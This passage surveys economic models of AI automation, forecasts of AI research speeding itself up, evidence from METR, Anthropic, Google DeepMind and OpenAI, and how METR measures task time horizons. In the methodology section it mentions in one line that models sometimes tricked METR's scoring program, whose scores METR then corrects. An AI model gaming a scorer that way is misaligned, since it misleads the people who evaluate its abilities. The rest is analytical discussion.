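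Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of US output, so with σ at 0.3, unlimited productivity in software would raise total output by less than 1%. They then suppose that AI does cognitive work worth a third of output, which is close to what Erdil's 46% of wages implies. Total output would rise by a little under a fifth with σ at 0.3, but more than triple with σ at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only indirectly.

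These calculations leave out inventions, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps people find new ideas and new ideas bring more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of US business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the model produces it because nothing in it slows growth once machines can do every essential task.

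A last weak link that is never automated makes little difference at first. In the slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything looks the same for about 75 years as one in which people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth then explodes in the first economy and slows down in the second. Decades of gradual growth would therefore be weak evidence against an abrupt change later.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, US business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Their historical estimates are less certain than they look, because they measured automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation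 was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

Critics who expect faster growth mostly accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the paper in which growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows, and so predicts growth of at least 30%. Jones says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

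### Whether the hardest tasks have an upper limit

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI means AI that can do every task a person can, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity. They prefer to measure complexity by the computing power a machine needs to do the task. They assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle rises exponentially, and they set σ at 0.5. The outcome then depends on how many very complex tasks there are and whether their complexity has a limit.

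In a business-as-usual scenario, the complexity of tasks has no upper limit. Machines start out doing 61% of tasks and take over 1% of the remaining ones each year, so after 20 years people still do about 32% of all tasks. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in step. In a second scenario, complexity has an upper limit, which machines reach after 20 years. Output growth settles at 18% a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete. In a third, machines reach the limit after five years, and wages collapse after about three.

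Wages collapse before machines can do every task because people earn more than machines only while there are enough tasks machines can't do to keep labour scarce. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and its tasks are strong complements. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share approaches 91%. Automation can therefore advance steadily while its effect on wages reverses as that share rises by a few percentage points.

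Korinek and Suh also model a scenario that combines the two kinds of task. In it, AI quickly automates many tasks, perhaps most cognitive ones, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when firms have built up enough capital for labour to become scarce again. Of their scenarios, this one is closest to a world in which AI automates office work abruptly and everything else gradually.

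The main argument for an upper limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so human tasks can't be infinitely complex. A counterargument is that people may refuse to let machines do some tasks that machines could do, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Nobody has measured how complex the hardest tasks are. Korinek and Suh also took the 20-year and 5-year figures from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, gave in May 2023, not from the model's results.

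### How much compute lies between the first tasks and the last

*GATE* (2025) is a model from the research group Epoch AI that connects investment in AI to automation and economic growth. Epoch AI tried to base the timing of automation on estimates of computing power rather than assumed dates. The measure is "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In the model, the largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and AI can do every task once that figure reaches about 3 × 10³⁶, roughly 11 orders of magnitude more. That threshold comes from a forecast based partly on the human brain and evolution, with a plausible range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

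In Epoch AI's *GATE*, whether automation is gradual or abrupt depends on the "FLOP gap", the distance between the compute at which AI starts to automate many more tasks and the compute at which it can do them all. By default, the gap covers 55% of the orders of magnitude of compute remaining before full automation. AI's share of tasks stays at 10% while compute grows by almost five orders of magnitude, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each further one. That rise would be about 10 points with the widest gap in the suggested range and about 21 with the narrowest. *GATE* acknowledges that it has only weak evidence for the size of the gap.

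Epoch AI's GATE model uses an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, the middle of a range from studies of whole economies. This is twice Jones and Tonetti's value, but the tasks are still complements. *Announcing GATE* reports that dramatic economic gains nonetheless arrive over roughly a decade, as AI automates more and more tasks. It also says that the model lets AI do physical work without robots, which makes automation too easy. But the model leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

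Some of the model's results are hard to believe. According to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, about eight times its recent rate. Much of this growth comes from assuming that a single planner knows how AI will develop and invests accordingly. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than 100 times the roughly $200 billion that the model takes as its starting point. Real investors don't know whether full automation will come, and each receives only part of the benefit, but optional settings let users account for both problems. I think the model is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting a particular year.

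### Reorganising work around a bottleneck

A common objection to all these models is that firms respond to bottlenecks, for example by moving workers to the tasks that still need them. Suppose people do all the work in an economy until machines take over a third of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantity. With σ at 0.3, output rises to 1.19 times its old level if the displaced workers stop working. If they spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets one and a half times as many workers and output rises to 1.78 times its old level. With σ at 0.61, output rises to 1.9 times its old level if the displaced workers stop working and 2.8 times if they move.

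*GATE* lets users choose between the two extremes of free movement and none, but real workers are somewhere in between. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most economic models assume workers can shift their effort between tasks at no cost. In Freund and Mann's estimates, the cost depends on the worker. When AI takes over information processing in an office, employees who are good with customers stay and earn more, while those who were best at the automated work leave for other occupations and lose income.

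Firms can also change the process so that it no longer needs the slow task. If code review holds up a software team, the team can keep human review for risky changes and rely on automatic tests and quick reversals for the rest. Empiricrafting's *Weak links, strong predictions* argues that substitution and reorganisation matter much more for the whole economy than for a single production process. This is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent. But economy-wide estimates of σ already reflect many past reorganisations and are still below 1. Some bottlenecks are also physical, as computing power may be for AI research, and a new workflow can only partly relieve those.

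Reorganisation can also make automation more abrupt. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a 2026 paper, finds that the gains depend on how the tasks AI can do are arranged in a workflow, as well as on how many there are. If AI can do the second and fourth steps of a process but not the third, a person has to take over in the middle. Once AI can do the third step too, the firm can hand over all three together. The largest returns therefore arrive only when AI passes a certain quality, and earlier improvements may seem to achieve little. Firms also need time to rebuild their processes, as factories did after they got electric motors, and this can delay the returns further.

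## The argument that AI research will speed itself up

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. This loop runs through the whole economy and takes decades. The main argument for abrupt automation concerns a similar loop inside a single AI company, where researchers improve the models and the models do a growing share of the researchers' work. Once the models do all of it, the company's research staff would grow as fast as its models improve, without the company hiring or training people.

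AI research consists largely of experiments. A researcher who suspects that a change to the training method would help has to write the code, try it on a small model, and decide from the results whether the change deserves a much larger trial. AI is automating the coding first. Deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them is harder for AI to learn, because these decisions are harder to check than code. AI researchers call this judgement "research taste".

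Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labour. More labour raises total research effort, though effort also depends on compute for experiments. More effort produces a more capable model. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress much faster, even if the loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating. An intelligence explosion would require each round of the loop to go faster than the last.

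### When each doubling comes faster

To test whether AI research will speed itself up, Davidson and others ask how much research improves software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed set of chips. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1.

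Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before it (2^(1/2)). The workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last (1.41/2). The doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, 6 and 4.2, and the first ten take 40 months altogether. The formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, which is impossible, so *r* must fall at some point as the software approaches its limits.

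If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before it. The workforce has only doubled by then, so the work takes twice as long. The doublings take 12 months, then 24, 48 and 96, so the first four take 15 years. AI can therefore do all the research without causing an explosion.

Both cases also assume that research needs only labour. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally and the company gets no more chips. Doubling the workforce then multiplies research effort by only 1.41. With *r* at 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and the company does research 1.41 times as fast, so every doubling takes 12 months. Fixed compute therefore raises the value of *r* above which an explosion occurs from 1 to 2.

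Estimates of *r* are uncertain partly because software efficiency is hard to define. Erdil, who has worked on several attempts to measure it, objects that the usual definition treats an improvement as equally useful at every scale. Many important improvements work only in very large training runs. If most improvements are like this, software progress would slow once a company stopped adding chips, and estimates based on past progress would overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

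### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's attempt to predict when this process will happen, using a three-stage model. The first stage ends at the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The original version of the model estimated the date of this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, adjusting for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research.

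Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling of the part above 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. The date is sensitive to the starting value. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought this was too low, while an Anthropic staff survey gave 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 to about September 2027.

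In the second stage, AI has automated coding but people still have better research taste. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips are scarce, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Further gains in coding matter less and less, because the company lacks the compute to run all the experiments it can now code.

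The third stage begins once AI does all the research. Better research taste gets more from each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In some simulations, superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) follows within months, while in others the acceleration fades until more compute arrives. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years. The forecasters had data for only some of the model's inputs and guessed the rest.

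The forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. In August, the three forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder had ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. In their new November forecast, Lifland and colleagues all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

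The biggest reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7, which was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

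They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of AI's help gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration gave a median of February 2027. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw heavily on METR's assessment and Anthropic's own data. The forecasters also reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong, and if its structure is at fault, selecting the simulations that fit the latest figure won't fix it.

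Others who expect rapid progress are less confident. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Davidson thinks the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but that it could still go either way.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR placed a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

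The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

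Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks that reading is untenable once unreleased internal models are included, which raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the baseline of 1 gives about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against a suggestion in Todd's earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the gain from Mythos might come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in compute. But METR thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025.

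Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, details of possible bottlenecks, and the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. METR saw the redacted evidence but said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

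Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

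### How much faster the researchers must be working

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

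Research effort combines labour with experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in effort, so two to three times the effort takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra estimates a gain of roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

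A tenfold gain in labour is much higher than most surveys suggest. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May said AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR suspected that even these answers were too high. Anthropic's staff may have gained far more by October, since they use unreleased models and the models have improved. But if the true gain in labour was only twofold, then AI can't have doubled the company's rate of progress under Cotra's assumptions, and something else must explain part of the acceleration.

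The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, suggests that the rate at which Anthropic's models improved may have roughly doubled in late 2025 because the company switched to reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

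This fits the public benchmark data about as well as METR's explanation and is compatible with METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. If the cause was a late switch to reasoning models, Anthropic would continue improving at its new, steady rate in 2027. The rate should instead keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research, unless a shortage of compute slows it or new ideas become harder to find.

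### Compute, data and the breadth of a researcher's job

Erdil gave his objections in April 2025, well before METR's assessment. He argued that AI research needs experimental compute and data as well as thought, so if the amount of thinking grew by many orders of magnitude, compute and data would soon become bottlenecks. He also argued that a researcher's job is much broader than writing code and reasoning about results, and that automating it should be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

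How much fixed compute matters depends on how well labour can substitute for it. Cotra's calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more labour can always raise research effort further. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. With the same elasticity but a weight of 0.2 on compute, unlimited labour could raise it fivefold. An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times would mean that Anthropic's research effort had probably already more than doubled, which would rule out the twofold limit but not the fivefold one.

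Davidson reaches a similar conclusion. METR's result is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute would limit progress to several times today's pace. It also doesn't test Erdil's point about improvements that work only at large scale, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

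The AI Futures Project has two further replies about compute. Researchers with better taste waste fewer experiments, so they make more progress with the same chips. A company with abundant AI labour could also move towards research that needs more thought and fewer chips. Both are plausible, but nobody knows how much they would speed up progress.

The project's answer to the point about data is weaker. In the model, data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland thought modelling it separately would probably lengthen his forecast a little. Kokotajlo named learning on the job and learning from few examples as two abilities that AI might still lack. Data would matter much less if AI could learn from few examples, but AI researchers might need a lot of data to give it that ability.

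Evidence from inside AI companies partly supports Erdil on the breadth of the job. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. He estimated that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. OpenAI's internal figure was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes, and Google's was 177 times shorter, or about 9 minutes.

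Redwood Research found a much smaller gap earlier in 2026. Using a 50% success rate, it estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. Naam's stricter success rate may account for part of the difference, as may his use of a general capability index to estimate time horizons. Even on his figures, AI could speed up research considerably by doing thousands of short tasks for people who plan the work. Doing the research without those people, as the third stage of the AI Futures Model requires, would be much harder.

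### Measurements at the AI companies

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. By Amdahl's law, doing 26% of the work instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold gain in labour would have to come mostly from helping people with the rest of their work, or from a large further increase in Claude's share by October.

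In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

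A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might supply much of the extra labour a company needs just to keep up its old pace. He may also have had newer models in mind. But the October report's measurements are better evidence about whether progress had accelerated by then than an executive's judgement is.

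Another kind of evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on November 22. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown.

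The sevenfold faster fall in pretraining loss counts against the idea that reasoning training explains all the recent acceleration, because pretraining comes first. It also adds data from a second company, on a different measure. But it doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast, since a small reduction in loss can require a large increase in compute or correspond to a large gain in ability. The loss data also can't show whether AI or people found the improvements.

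| Company | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rise in capability score since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | Rise in internal capability index, October 2026 | Steady |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes needing a person, October 2026 | About 88% |
| OpenAI | Fall in pretraining loss since early 2026 | About 7 times the earlier rate |

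*Measurements of AI progress and of AI's part in research at three companies.*

The companies may differ in how much they have gained from AI, but they also measure different things. For example, a company could have AI lead a quarter of its research projects while people still contribute to nearly every code change. The strongest evidence for acceleration is about how fast models are improving. Evidence that AI caused the improvement is weaker, and there is little evidence yet that the effect will grow with each new model.

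### From AI research to other knowledge work

A Superhuman AI Researcher would not necessarily be able to do the bookkeeping company's engineering job, let alone run the company. The AI Futures Model converts ability at AI research into ability at other work, but its creators call this step very rough. They expect the other abilities to follow soon, because such an AI could work on whatever the models still lacked. Erdil instead thinks AI has to automate much of the economy before progress can accelerate greatly, because that automation would provide the necessary chips, data and investment.

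The answer depends on what the AI researchers discover. Better methods for learning from a few examples would help with almost any job, including those with few records to learn from. Better ways to practise on tasks with automatic checks would help mostly with coding and mathematics. Progress so far has been faster on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check were about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. It had expected them to be about four times longer.

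An explosion in software efficiency would also weaken Erdil's argument that the world has too few chips to replace remote workers. If efficiency doubled ten times, and the gains applied to running models as well as training them, the same chips could do 1,024 times as much work. The Nvidia chips that he equated with four million human brains would then equal about four billion, enough to fill every remote job if the AI workers had the necessary abilities.

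Other firms would still take time to adopt these AI workers. AI research can avoid most of that delay because the company that builds the model also uses it, often before outsiders have access. Other employers might therefore see several years of improvement in one release and then take years to reorganise around it.

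## How success falls as tasks get longer

Newman, Naam and the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to judge how close AI is to doing long tasks. A time horizon is one point on a success-length curve, which shows how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. If the curve is steep, a model that usually succeeds at one-hour tasks usually fails at ten-hour ones, and as models improve, they start to succeed at one range of lengths after another. If the curve is flat, success rates rise a little at every length as models improve. METR found a steep curve on mostly software tasks, while Mertens and colleagues found a nearly flat one on written tasks from most occupations.

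### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The tasks are self-contained, with instructions clear enough that a program can score the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version of the task set METR used in early 2026. For 29% of them, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

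Each model then attempts every task six times. METR looks for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, corrects those scores, and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₁₀ T

Here *p* is the chance of success, *T* is the time the task takes a person, *a* reflects the model's general ability, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when the model succeeds half the time, about 1.4 at 80% and about 2.2 at 90%.

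The time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are 0, meaning the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR also publishes the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't mean the model can do any two hours of an employee's work. The people METR timed were new to each project, so the engineer at the bookkeeping company might need much less than two hours for a similar task in her own code. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. When METR had people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, the models did substantially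 worse.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR introduced time horizons in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues). The paper estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks for the newer models and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days.

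Recent progress has been faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models now reach 27 hours, up from 50 minutes. That is about five doublings, or one every four months between the two reports, although the figures come from different tasks.

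METR needed new tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones to measure reliably. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million.

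Many long tasks also have no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to work that is easy to check.

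Outside researchers have confirmed the trend but are less sure of the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for several kinds of error in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made horizons 28% to 47% longer. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could change too.

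Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already above 30 minutes, so the similar difficulty of tasks within that range can't explain the growth since then.

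### MIT FutureTech's worker ratings

Mertens and colleagues began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words, each with all the information needed for an answer. The July 2026 results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario.

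People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers more than 60,000 times, without knowing that AI had written them. They also estimated how long each task would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours. Across all models, 60% of answers succeeded, meaning a manager would accept them without edits, but only 27% earned the top score, for work better than an average employee's.

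The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They improved by similar amounts on shorter and longer tasks. If this trend continues, the success rate would reach 88% to 97% by 2030, and models would almost always produce work of average quality by 2035. Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing compute so fast. But all 41 models came out before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so the projections may also be too low.

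### What a tenfold increase in length does

Mertens and colleagues at MIT used the same formula as METR to relate success to task length. In their data, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. When they fitted one curve to METR's 2025 data, the drop was 1.08. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks at one length, its success rate on tasks ten times longer would be 53% by the MIT estimate and 34% by the estimate from METR's data.

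A single curve fitted to many models' results is flatter than each model's own curve. Suppose one model completes almost every task under a minute, another completes almost every task under two hours, and each fails at nearly everything longer than its limit. Their combined success rate is about 100% below a minute, about 50% from one minute to two hours, and close to zero beyond that. Because the two drops are so far apart, a smooth curve fitted to the combined results is much flatter than either model's own curve.

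GPT-5's own curve is steeper. Its log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0 as task length increases 5.5-fold, from 25 to 137 minutes. That is a fall of about 1.88 for each tenfold increase in length, so a 60% success rate would drop to 19% on tasks ten times longer. The decline is still gradual. The curve implies that GPT-5 succeeded at 90% of nine-minute tasks and 10% of 34-hour tasks, which are more than 200 times longer.

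Mertens and colleagues found a somewhat steeper curve for the best models alone, with the log-odds of success falling by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in task length. At that rate, tasks would have to become about 14 orders of magnitude longer for success to fall from 90% to 10%. No real set of tasks covers such a range, so in practice tasks of every length are partly automatable at the same time.

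### How quickly success rises

The same formula shows how long it takes for tasks of a given length to go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.301*b*, because log₁₀ 2 is 0.301. If the time horizon doubles every *D* years, models must gain exactly that much in *D* years to make up for it. Their yearly gain in log-odds is therefore:

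g = 0.301 b / D

At 10% success, the log-odds are −2.197, and at 90% they are +2.197. The difference is 4.39, so the change takes 4.39/*g* years.

For the best models in the MIT study, the slope *b* is 0.308 and the task length at any given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, or 0.225 years. The yearly gain is therefore 0.41, and the transition takes 10.7 years. With METR's slope of 1.08 and its recent doubling time of 0.3 years, the yearly gain is 1.08 and the transition takes about four years.

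| Curve | Fall in log-odds per tenfold length | Horizon doubles every | Yearly gain in log-odds | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, best models | 0.31 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 10.7 |
| METR, one curve for all models | 1.08 | 7 months | 0.56 | 7.9 |
| METR, one curve for all models | 1.08 | 3.6 months | 1.08 | 4.1 |
| METR, GPT-5 alone | 1.88 | 7 months | 0.97 | 4.5 |
| METR, GPT-5 alone | 1.88 | 3.6 months | 1.88 | 2.3 |

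*Time for success on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 10% to 90%, if the slope and the doubling time stay the same.*

The estimates using METR's slopes combine curves from 2025 with a doubling time from late 2026, and GPT-5 is only one model. Assuming a constant slope is reasonable, though. Nguyen and Fithian gave all the models in METR's data the same slope while letting their general ability differ. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared slope predicted results left out of the fitting better than separate slopes did. Mertens and colleagues likewise found almost the same slope for older and newer models.

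Horizons grow faster in the MIT data than in METR's, even though success rates rise more slowly. This is because success in the MIT data falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success lengthens the horizon a lot. For the best models in the MIT data, the task length at 60% success is about 1,500 times the length at 80% success. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, and comparing horizon doubling times between the two studies is misleading.

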